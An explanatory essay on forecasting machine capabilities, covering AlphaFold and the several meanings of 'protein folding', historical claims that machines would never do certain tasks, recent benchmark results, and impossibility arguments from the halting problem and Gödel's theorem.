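# Predicting what future machines can do: failed claims of impossibility and the case of protein folding

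## What it means to predict a machine's capabilities

Predicting machines' capabilities means saying in advance which tasks they will and will not be able to perform. A capability is a task that a machine can perform to a stated standard, however it does so. A program that beats grandmasters at chess is capable of playing at that level, even if it does not think like a grandmaster. Many forecasts about computers claim that no machine will ever perform a particular task.

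In a typical dispute over such a denial, a sceptic says that no computer, however powerful, could design a new kind of self-copying molecular machine without years of laboratory work. The sceptic argues that nobody has the data on how such tiny parts behave, and that the equations of physics would take far too much computation to solve for so many atoms at once. An opponent replies that people said the same about protein folding, since a protein's shape also depends on many weak forces in delicate balance. In 2020, AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicted many such shapes about as accurately as laboratories measure them.

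The reply has some merit, but how much it should persuade the sceptic depends on what people had denied about protein folding and on what AlphaFold2 then did. Both are less clear than the reply suggests.

### Three problems with one name

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that a cell strings together in an order set by its genes. In water the chain folds, usually into one particular shape, and what the protein does in the body depends on that shape. McDonough (2024) points out in *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?* that nearly all drugs act on proteins, for example by fitting into a pocket in the molecule. In the early 1960s Christian Anfinsen and Edgar Haber showed that a purified enzyme, ribonuclease, folds correctly in salty water with nothing else from the cell present. In *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022) take this experiment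 as proof that the order of the amino acids alone determines the shape, though some larger proteins get stuck while folding and need helper molecules, and a few switch between shapes.

If a protein's sequence determines its shape, someone could in principle compute the shape from the sequence. Doing so would save a great deal of laboratory work. John Kendrew's model of myoglobin, the first of any protein, was finished in 1958 after more than two decades of work, and a laboratory today still typically needs weeks or months to determine each new structure.

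People use the name "protein folding" for this computation and for two other problems.

Structure prediction is the computation just described, from a protein's sequence of amino acids to its final three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold2 succeeded at this within limits. The systems biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, an admirer of the program who had built an earlier one for the same task, described those limits just after CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind test in which groups predict structures not yet published. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020) lists five tasks that the press lumps together as protein folding, ranging from the shape of one compact section of a protein to the shape of several proteins joined together and the motion of folding itself. AlQuraishi credited AlphaFold2 with only one of them, predicting the shape of a single chain, without metals or other attached molecules, when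 the program also receives a list of related sequences. He expected it to come within three or four ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) on that task more than nine times in ten. His statement is a good model for describing a capability because it gives the inputs, the help allowed, the accuracy and the success rate.

The verdict can change if any of those terms changes. AlphaFold 3, the successor program, predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, from drugs to DNA. McDonough reported big strides there. The blogger couteiral, in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, judges that nobody can trust its predictions, because the program tends to reproduce examples from its training and sometimes places atoms on top of one another. Both verdicts can be right, since a program can improve greatly and still fall short of what a working chemist needs. The choice of inputs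 matters as much. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, an essay against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the success was predictable, argues that evolution kept only chains that fold dependably, and that a program trained on those must fail on the far larger set of all possible chains. The essay argues this from complexity theory and tests no program on such chains, but it is right that "predicts protein structures" is an incomplete description unless it specifies which proteins.

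AlphaFold2 does not predict a protein's folding pathway, the sequence of shapes it passes through on the way to its final one. The program learned from a public archive of structures that laboratories had solved, and every protein in that archive had finished folding before anyone measured it. Chen and colleagues compare the result to skipping to the last scene of a film, which shows the ending but not the reasons for it. *Decoding an Amino Acid Sequence to Extract Information on Protein Folding* says that structure prediction may be solved but that the folding process is not. Part of the difficulty is that folding involves events lasting from microseconds to several seconds, and simulations that follow every atom did not reach one millisecond until 2010.

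Researchers have made partial progress on pathways with methods that need less computation. The program *Pathfinder* generates a large sample of shapes that a chain might take and estimates how likely the chain is to pass from one to another. In a test on 34 proteins, it gave the correct pathway for 11 widely studied ones and did poorly on 6. Experiments have not yet confirmed its predictions for the other 17. AlQuraishi would not guess whether a general solution to the pathway problem will take five years, ten or a hundred.

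Strictly speaking, "simulated protein folding" means imitating, step by step, the process by which a protein folds. AlphaFold2 did not do this, so it is inaccurate to cite it as a case of AI simulating protein folding. McDonough reports that AlQuraishi and his colleague Nazim Bouatta examined OpenFold, an openly published counterpart of AlphaFold2, and found that during training the model learned to represent proteins first in one dimension, then in two, then in three, an order unrelated to how a real chain folds. The loose usage is understandable, because specialists have long treated structure prediction as one part of a wider "folding problem". The review *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* follows the biophysicist Ken Dill and his coworkers in dividing that problem into three parts: the balance of forces that favours the final shape, the mechanism that lets a chain reach it quickly,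 and the prediction of structure from sequence.

Chen and colleagues go further and reserve the word "solved" for predictions that start from physics and chemistry. This fails as an objection to AlphaFold2's capability, because the task was to output the right shape and the program does so. It is a stronger objection to using AlphaFold2 as a reply to the sceptic about molecular machines. That sceptic doubted that a computer could work out how matter behaves where few measurements exist, whereas AlphaFold2 had nearly 200,000 measured structures to draw on.

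Protein design reverses the prediction problem by starting with a desired shape or function and looking for a sequence that will fold accordingly. This is easier than prediction in one respect, because a designer can choose chains that fold especially predictably, while a predictor has to work with whatever chains occur in nature. But a designed protein usually also has to perform a function in a crowded, watery cell, such as speeding up one reaction and no other, and the correct shape does not guarantee that it will. The opening dispute about molecular machines is closer to design than to either of the other problems, so success in structure prediction bears on it only indirectly.

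### Possibility, timing, method and effects

A forecast about a machine can answer four questions: whether a feat is possible, when it will happen, what method will achieve it, and what effects it will have. People switch between these questions without noticing. Chen and colleagues write that few "thought it possible or saw it coming" when describing AlphaFold2's achievement, which combines a belief about possibility with one about timing. A biochemist who in 2010 expected accurate structure prediction by 2050 would not have seen AlphaFold2 coming, but would still have believed that such prediction was possible.

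AlQuraishi's own record shows that a forecaster can be right about what is possible but wrong about when or how it will happen. He was working on protein structure prediction himself, so he presumably thought it worth attempting. In 2018 he expected programs to get the fine details of most proteins right only in the late 2020s, but AlphaFold2 did it in 2020, most of a decade earlier. Looking back, he added that he might even have called such accuracy unreachable without simulating the physics, so by his own account he was probably wrong about the method too.

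His explanation of the error in timing is useful beyond biology. In an engineering problem, he argues, competent experts know what has to be done and are unsure only whether they have the resources. In a scientific problem, nobody knows how to reach the answer. Finding it may take a year or a century, and it may then turn out to be easier than most engineering. Structure prediction was a scientific problem before AlphaFold2, so his expertise did little to help him predict when it would be solved. He now considers most of the remaining cases, such as proteins in groups or with unusual ingredients, to be engineering problems, and the folding pathway to be still a scientific one. This classification is also a forecast, and AlphaFold 3's trouble with binding suggests that some of those cases may need more than carrying out known steps.

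People often mistake a claim about one method for a claim about what is possible at all. When AlQuraishi released a program in 2018 that learned protein structures from data, the consensus among his colleagues, as he recalled it to McDonough, was that "ultimately you need physics to make this really work". This is a claim of impossibility, a statement that no machine, or no machine of a given kind, can ever do a stated task. But it covers only machines that learn patterns without a physical model, so someone who believed it could still expect a physics-based program to succeed. AlphaFold2 is strong evidence against it, though perhaps not decisive, since Chen and colleagues describe the new programs as combining learned patterns with physical and geometric constraints. Old statements that computers would "never" do something need to be read with the same care, because if the speaker meant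 a particular technique, a later success by another technique does not refute the statement.

Predicting a machine's capabilities is also different from predicting its effects, which depend on much besides the machine. By the end of 2022, two years after AlphaFold2's debut, scientists could look up more than 200 million predicted protein structures, compared with the nearly 200,000 that laboratories had measured. Yet Bouatta told McDonough in 2024 that treatments for disease had not advanced as much as some people might have anticipated, and that finding drugs also requires knowing how proteins move and why some of them misfold. Someone in 2015 could have predicted AlphaFold2's capabilities exactly and still been wrong to expect a wave of cures by 2024.

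### Claims with and without a date

A dated claim is about what will or will not happen by a given time, as in "by the end of 2030 a program will predict the folding pathways of most small proteins". An undated claim is that something will never happen or will happen one day, as in "no program will ever predict folding pathways".

Whether a claim has a date determines how evidence can confirm or refute it. Anyone can check a prediction about 2030 at the end of that year, and after enough such checks an observer can judge how good a forecaster is. A claim that machines will never perform a task is refuted if a machine performs it, but no amount of waiting confirms it. Short of a proof, its defender can say only that it has not failed yet. A claim that machines will perform the task "one day" is confirmed by a success, but only a proof can refute it. A list of "nevers" that events have settled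 will therefore contain only failures, because events cannot separate the correct ones from those that have not failed yet. A long list of failed "nevers" is weaker evidence than it looks, since it would exist even if most such claims were true.

Forecasters estimate the chances of a new case by comparing it to a set of past cases, called a reference class. For a claim that no machine will ever write a good novel, the reference class might be all published claims that no machine would ever master some art. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. If machines went on to master 30 of 40 such arts, the base rate of mastery is 75%.

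Calculating a base rate takes judgement about both the numerator and the denominator, even in a tidy experiment. Pathfinder was right on 11 of 34 proteins, or 32%. If we leave out the 17 proteins whose pathways nobody has yet confirmed, it was right on 11 of 17, or 65%. This problem is worse for claims about machines, because so many of them are undated and therefore unsettled.

The choice of class matters even more. Someone who says "People said the same about protein folding" is proposing a class and giving only one example of it. If the class is scientific calculations that experts thought too hard for computers, it includes both protein structure and the design of molecular machines, and the precedent is encouraging. If the class is problems for which a large public archive of solved examples already exists, it includes protein structure but not the design of molecular machines. The choice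 cannot be made by arithmetic. Someone has to argue that one resemblance matters more than another, and this is usually the real disagreement between the two sides.

### Four positions

People who argue about what machines will do tend to take one of four positions. Some distrust any claim that machines will never do something, because machines have done so many things that critics had ruled out. Others hold that mathematics or physics makes certain feats impossible in principle, and that surprises elsewhere, however many, do not weaken a proof. A third group thinks that nobody can foresee inventions, because describing a future discovery in enough detail would amount to making it. This group distrusts confident promises as much as confident denials. A fourth group extrapolates measured performance instead of predicting individual inventions, because performance has often risen along a regular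 curve even when nobody could say which method would come next.

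## The case for distrusting claims that machines will never do something

When computers were only a few years old, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out much of their theory, collected claims people had made to him about what machines would never do (*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing, 1950). His critics held that no machine would ever have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, learn from experience, use words properly, enjoy strawberries and cream or do something really new.

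The critics usually gave no reasons. Turing suspected that most of them were relying on "scientific induction", which means drawing a general conclusion from the cases one has seen. Someone who has seen thousands of machines, each useful for only one narrow job, naturally concludes that all machines must be like that.

Induction is often sensible, as in Turing's example of a burnt child who fears the fire, but it fails when the new case differs from the old ones in a way that matters. Turing compared critics who judged all machines by the ones they had seen to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought many of the limits people had noticed in machines came from their tiny storage, so a critic who complained that machines had no variety in their behaviour was really describing small memories. Until shortly before he wrote, a machine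 that could store even a thousand digits was very rare. He considered ten million binary digits practicable with the techniques of 1950, and said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than a thousand million to pass as human in a typed conversation.

This argument undermines a common reason for saying "never", but it does not show that machines will succeed. Turing admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". He also warned that human works and customs are poor material for induction unless the sample is very large. That warning applies equally to anyone who argues that the next "never" will fail because earlier ones did, since they too are generalising about human works from a fairly small sample.

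### Clarke's two kinds of failure

*Hazards of Prophecy*, by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962), collects cases from the history of technology in which scientists wrongly said something was impossible, and sorts them into failures of nerve and failures of imagination.

In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, and that a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew, releases less than 1,500. He concluded that shooting anything at the Moon was "basically impossible". But the fuel does not have to escape with the cargo, so a rocket can make up for a low yield per gram by burning more fuel. In 1959 a Soviet rocket burned several hundred tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen and put half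 a ton on the Moon. The astronomer J. W. Campbell made a subtler mistake in 1941, when he calculated that a return trip to the Moon would require a million tons at take-off for every pound carried. Clarke estimated the true figure at about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed an inefficient route and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel counteracting gravity.

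A failure of imagination is more forgivable. The forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we could never learn what the stars are made of. Scientists later did so with the spectroscope, which reveals a star's chemical make-up from its light. The physicist Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to discover the structure of the atom, made fun of people who expected to harness its energy. As Clarke explains, Rutherford had not considered that someone might find a nuclear reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start. Physicists in Chicago ran the first chain reaction five years after his death.

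Clarke drew a half-joking law from these cases. When a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he calls it impossible, he is "very probably wrong". (In physics, Clarke added, "elderly" means over thirty.)

One of Clarke's targets had already objected to this kind of argument. In 1936 a reviewer in the journal *Nature* dismissed a book on space travel whose author had reminded readers that people once thought flying machines impossible too. The reviewer replied that such an analogy "may be misleading". He was wrong about space travel, but he had a point about the analogy. Calculations by Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, Robert Goddard and Hermann Oberth, not the success of aeroplanes, had shown that rockets could reach the Moon. The critics had not read those calculations, though the precedent of flight gave them a good reason to.

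Clarke himself went further, claiming that people will achieve anything "theoretically possible" if they want it enough. "Theoretically possible" excludes feats that a theorem or a law of physics forbids, and Clarke called perpetual motion a wild dream. His law is about scientists' judgement of what is feasible, and he supports it only with cases in which they judged badly.

### Translation and the box in the pen

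Clarke's collection includes an early claim that a computer would never be built. In the nineteenth century the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, but could not get parts made precisely enough to finish it. Babbage died in 1871, and about a dozen years later his biographer wrote that the engine would doubtless "forever remain, a theoretical possibility". Nobody has completed the engine, so the prediction is still literally true. But Clarke counts it as a failure because by the 1940s engineers were building electronic machines on the same principles.

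The claim most worth examining came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist in Jerusalem who had organised the first conference on machine translation in 1952. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) told a four-sentence story about a small boy, John, who looks for his toy box and is happy when he finds it. The third sentence is "The box was in the pen." A "pen" can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and many languages use different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose correctly.

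He reasoned that grammar and a dictionary are not enough to settle the matter. Readers know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and therefore which could hold which. When he put this to colleagues, they suggested giving the machine the same knowledge. He answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia, which was "utterly chimerical" because people know an unlimited number of facts. For example, someone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on.

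The example of the chairs proves less than Bar-Hillel wanted. It shows that nobody could store every fact separately, but he conceded that a machine might infer the extra facts, as people do. His remaining objection was that nobody had yet made a serious proposal for how a machine would draw the right inferences at the right moment. That was true in 1960, but extending it to every "imaginable" program is the kind of induction that Turing had described ten years earlier.

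Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) went further in *The Future of Machine Translation*, predicting that fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. He illustrated the problem with the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", where only someone who knows the physics can tell whether the protons are slow too. Other specialists found his case persuasive, including Oettinger (1963), who also worked on machine translation and accepted the main outlines of the argument.

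For a long time the machines did as badly as he expected. Sixty years later, *The Box is in the Pen* (2020), by Jie He and colleagues, tested translation programs on 1,200 sentences that only common sense can disambiguate. Given a right and a wrong translation of each sentence, the programs preferred the right one at most about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In March 2023 the computer scientist Ernest Davis could still easily find simple sentences that the leading systems mistranslated. His collection, *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2016), which he has kept updating, includes a warning not to treat it as a benchmark. He picks sentences that cause failures, so the collection shows that the errors still happened but not how often.

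Large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from vast amounts of text, can now generally interpret the pen in a story like John's as a playpen. A correct answer to Bar-Hillel's own sentence is weak evidence, because the sentence has been reprinted so often that the answer may have been in the training data. But the models also handle new sentences of the same type. Whether they translate as well as a qualified professional depends on the languages, the text and the judge, but they have approached that level, which he said would never happen.

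So Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but wrong that no machine could have it. He had assumed that someone would have to write the encyclopedia. In 1962 he did consider machines that learn, but called speculation about using them for translation premature at best. In his longer survey of 1960, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, he also criticized what he saw as the overestimation of statistics. Programs that learn statistical patterns from text eventually proved him wrong.

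### What Dreyfus wrote and what people remember

In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, argued that computers still could not play a decent game of chess. He was responding to the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who had predicted that a computer would be world champion by 1967, and he cited a program that had lost to a ten-year-old. Dreyfus was right on both points. He is reputed to have said that computers would never play chess, but he denied this in print. The story took hold partly because a program called Mac Hack then beat him, and his opponents used the loss against him.

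Dreyfus's claims about AI as a whole are harder to defend. In his 1965 paper, *Alchemy and AI*, he suggested that the limit of what computers could do "may be near". He asked what researchers could do at the time towards building intelligent machines and answered "Nothing directly", adding that in the long run they would have to think about machines that were not digital. He later maintained that he had never called AI's goals impossible. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives that denial little weight, because the 1965 paper as written strongly suggests that progress had a ceiling.

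Armstrong and colleagues were nonetheless impressed by how much Dreyfus got right. He had noticed that early successes led to lofty claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he correctly expected the optimism of 1965 to follow the same pattern. He also saw why the programs of his day would struggle. They followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols, whereas people rely on context and unconscious processes to recognise objects and understand ambiguous sentences. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that he was often right for the right reasons, and that his main error was to make his predictions too extreme. By 2014 digital computers could beat every human at chess, produce understandable translations of most passages and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are ambiguous and full of puns. Dreyfus had not foreseen that researchers would develop new methods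 to get round the obstacles he described.

Dreyfus's case is a reason not to dismiss every claim that machines will never do something. In 1965 he was an outsider with no background in computing who contradicted the experts, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that people then had good grounds to reject what he said. Rejecting it would still have been a mistake, because a reader who ignored him on the grounds that sceptics are usually wrong would have expected far too much progress over the next twenty years. His paper was most useful as an account of the limits of existing methods, which he mistakenly took to be limits of digital computers in general.

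### From chess to ChatGPT

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book on minds and formal systems, Douglas Hofstadter speculated more specifically that no program able only to play chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have to be generally intelligent, and might decline a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by searching enormous numbers of positions. This is the clearest refutation in the record because Hofstadter had specified the kind of machine that would fail.

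In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave driving as an example of work that people would keep doing. They described a left turn across oncoming traffic, during which a driver takes in a constant stream of sights and sounds, and found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules that can replicate a driver's behavior". Evidence from that year supported them. In March 2004 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert, and the best vehicle covered little more than seven. But in 2010 Google revealed that its experimental cars had been driving in ordinary traffic, with a person on board to take over if necessary. In October 2020 its sister company Waymo opened a ride service to the general public around Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody at the wheel.

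Levy and Murnane had not quite said "never", but they were advising people on which jobs would remain human, and for that purpose it does not matter how the car makes the turn. That holds even though, as a defender could point out, nobody has discovered the set of rules they had in mind, and the cars instead depend heavily on patterns learned from data.

Claims about language models have failed much faster. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. This looks more like a failure of nerve than of imagination, since the method that succeeded was already in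 use and mainly needed to be scaled up. LeCun's wider thesis, that language models are not a route to human-level intelligence, does not depend on this example.

In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, wrote in the *New York Times* that the predictions of language models such as ChatGPT would "always be superficial and dubious". They suggested that a model might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people, when it means that there is no point in talking to him. Language models, including those of that period, generally get the sentence right. The word "always" also looks wrong now, because the successors of those models solve research-level problems in mathematics. A defender can fairly object that the newer models are a different kind of machine, since developers now train them on images as well as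 text and reward them for correct solutions. But this objection narrows the claim from machines in general to models trained in one particular way.

### Tests built to resist machines

Researchers also design tests to find tasks that machines cannot yet do, and most of them expect machines to pass these tests eventually. But people often cite a low score as evidence that machines will never do the task, so it matters how long low scores last.

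*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes two tests on which AI scores rose quickly. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorising answers does not help. The best-known language models went from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, and then OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematicians involved called their best guesses at what would stump AI. The best score was 2% when it appeared in November 2024, and o3 reached 25% within months.

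Both tests then got harder versions. In July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI added a top level, Tier 4, to FrontierMath. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), the best model at the time solved about 5% of the level's 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the level saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish strong models.

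The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the test in between. It had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected Tier 4 has only 43 problems (Epoch AI, 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Some correct solutions may therefore have been marked wrong in 2025. But even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and the 2025 model had really solved all of them, its true score would still have been below 50%.

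ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported a score of 0.50% for the best AI system. By July the foundation had measured 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and in September it measured 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra's score was measured with the foundation's Standard harness, software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. With a different harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. The foundation treats the Standard figure as the fair comparison, but whether Astra has "solved" the games depends on how much help the test allows.

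These tests confirm Turing's point about samples. Their makers look for tasks that defeat current models, so a near-zero score at launch is expected and is weak evidence of what later models will do. The rapid rise in scores afterward should also be discounted somewhat, because a famous test gives AI companies a target, and skills that nobody measures may improve more slowly.

| Source and date | What was in doubt | Reason or basis | What happened |
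|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage's biographer, about 1883 | The Analytical Engine would forever remain a theoretical possibility | Nobody could make the parts precisely enough | Engineers built computers on its principles in the 1940s, though nobody has completed the engine |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 and 1962 | No imaginable program could tell which "pen" is meant; machine translation would never approach qualified translators | It would need a universal encyclopedia | Programs still did poorly in 2020; language models now generally resolve such cases |
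| Dreyfus, 1965 | Digital computers were perhaps near their limit | Explicit rules cannot capture context and unconscious skill | Correct about the programs of his day, wrong about digital computers |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | No program that only plays chess would beat everyone | Top-level chess needs general intelligence | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | It was hard to imagine rules for turning across traffic | Drivers handle too many factors at once | Waymo offered the public driverless rides from 2020, within a limited area |
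| LeCun, 2022 | Models trained on text would never learn that an object moves with its table | No text explains it | Chatbots answered correctly within about a year |
| Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023 | Predictions of such systems would always be superficial | They cannot explain the rules of syntax | Models read the example correctly; later ones solve research-level mathematics |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 | No "never"; a test meant to stump AI | Best score about 5% | 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026 |
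| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | No "never"; games that people can solve and models could not | Best score 0.50% | 62.7% on the Standard harness in September 2026 |

The reasons in the table are better than the conclusions. Nobody could write Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia or Levy and Murnane's rules of the road, and Dreyfus was right that explicit rules miss much of what people do. They all went wrong by assuming that a machine knows only what someone has written into it. Machines that learn from data made that assumption false, and LeCun and Chomsky then underestimated how far the same approach would go. Because this one change of method accounts for most of the failures, the record is less impressive than its length suggests. It is good evidence against "never" when the obstacle is that nobody can spell out the knowledge, but much weaker evidence for other obstacles, such as a lack of data to learn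 from.

### Successes that supposedly do not count

Enthusiasts often complain that once a machine has done something, critics decide that it did not really count. Turing had already met this reaction. He wrote that if you claim a machine can do one of the things it supposedly cannot, and describe how, you will not make much of an impression, because people think that the method, being mechanical, must be "really rather base". In his 1979 book, Hofstadter repeats the computer scientist Larry Tesler's joke that AI is whatever machines have not done yet.

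The complaint is fair when the original claim was about performance. Someone who said that no machine would beat the world chess champion cannot defend that claim after Deep Blue's 1997 win by saying that it only searched through moves. But people may also learn something about the feat itself. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won its first game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not. This was a reasonable belief to give up, since a machine without general intelligence was playing superbly. By 2023 he no longer found this kind of explanation enough. Grey and Segerie quote him on the "unreachable goals", from translation to poetry, that machines had begun to reach at an accelerating pace. He had once thought human-like AI was hundreds of years away, and he now described a kind of terror.

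Enthusiasts also move the goalposts when they count a narrow success as the whole feat. In 1962 Bar-Hillel expected the United States or the Soviet Union to stage a demonstration in which a computer translated an entire scientific article, and he warned that few newspaper readers would be able to judge the result. The headlines that credited AlphaFold2 with solving all of protein folding were the kind of misjudgment he feared. Both sides should judge the machine by the standard in the original claim, set before anyone knew the outcome.

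Some claims set a standard that no performance could meet. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied by imagining a machine that could defend its sonnet under questioning, explaining why "a spring day" would spoil the metre and why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss such a machine as "an easy contrivance". Current language models can hold that conversation, so anyone who thought it beyond machines was wrong. But the conversation doesn't settle whether they meet Jefferson's condition, which is about what the machine feels.

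## The case that some feats are ruled out in principle

Bar-Hillel called his 1960 paper a demonstration, but neither he nor any of the other sceptics whose predictions failed had a proof. They were predicting what engineers would manage to build, and people often get such predictions wrong. Their poor record is no reason to doubt a conclusion that follows logically from premises everyone accepts. For example, no number of surprising inventions makes it more likely that someone will find two even numbers with an odd sum. Clarke allowed for such limits by promising only what is "theoretically possible".

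The claim that some feats are impossible in principle holds when a theorem rules out the feat itself. But theorems apply to exactly defined objects, such as formal systems or circuits, so someone still has to show that the real machine and task fit the definitions. Most disputes over impossibility proofs are about that step.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to work out, given the text of any program and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. In 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer, Turing in essence proved that no program can solve this problem.

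The proof starts from the assumption that such a program, H, exists. H takes any program and input, always finishes, and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs for ever". A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D goes into an endless loop if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever".

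Now suppose we run D on its own text. If H predicts that D stops, D runs for ever, and if H predicts that D runs for ever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts our assumption that it is always right, so H cannot exist.

Nobody has found a gap in the proof in ninety years. It doesn't depend on the computer's speed, memory or programming language, so it applies to the machines that run today's language models as well as those of the 1940s.

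However, the theorem rules out only a single program that always finishes and is always right about every program and every input. A program that may sometimes answer "don't know" is possible, and useful. In the 2000s researchers at Microsoft built one called Terminator, which could prove that some code for controlling devices would always finish. People can also work out whether each program in a limited class finishes. In 2024 an online collaboration finished doing so for every Turing machine (the idealised computer that Turing had defined) with five internal states and two symbols, when started on a blank tape. Of those that stop, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps.

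People have no general method for the halting problem either. A short program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists, and for more than 250 years no mathematician could say whether the program would stop.

The halting problem suggests three questions to ask about any argument that a machine cannot perform some feat:

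- Does the formal statement describe the feat that people care about?
- Would the argument also show that human beings cannot do it? If they already do it, something in the argument is wrong.
- Would an approximate solution, or one that works on most cases, be good enough?

No program can infallibly detect endless loops in all software. This theorem does not imply that computers will never be much use for finding such loops, because programmers would be glad of a tool that worked most of the time.

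### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a closely related theorem shows that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

The logician Kurt Gödel published the theorem in 1931. It is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof so explicit that a program could check every proof. Gödel showed that if such a system includes basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it cannot prove some true statements of arithmetic.

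The halting problem gives a quick proof that no formal system can both prove only truths and settle every statement of the form "this program stops on this input". If such a system existed, a computer could solve the halting problem by listing the system's proofs until it reached one that settled the case, but no computer can solve the halting problem. Gödel's own proof also constructs, for each system F, a statement G that is true exactly if F cannot prove it.

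Lucas and Penrose reason roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly what a human mathematician can prove. Its output then consists of the theorems of a formal system, F.
2. If F is consistent, the statement G is true but F cannot prove it.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can prove something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning works against every machine.

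The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already identified the weak point in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture everything the mathematician could ever prove, so it would be enormously complicated, and nobody is in a position to know that such a system contains no contradiction. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that seemed to him obviously true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they contradicted each other.

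The argument therefore depends on mathematicians reasoning without error and knowing that they do. Specialists have long been uneasy about this assumption. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) names Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman among those who objected to treating human thought as infallible, and offers a theorem about the limits of reasoning agents that does not require infallibility.

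People also have a limit much like the machine's. In a reply to Lucas, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley proposed a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas would contradict himself if he did. This does not make him a worse thinker than his readers, just as being unable to prove its own G does not make a machine a worse mathematician than we are.

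Even if the argument succeeded, it would rule out only a machine that matched an ideal mathematician and never made a mistake. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that theorems of this sort do not limit how intelligent a machine can be if it is not expected to be infallible. A machine that proved most of what human mathematicians prove, and made mistakes about as often as they do, would be a very good mathematician.

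### From perceptrons to transformers

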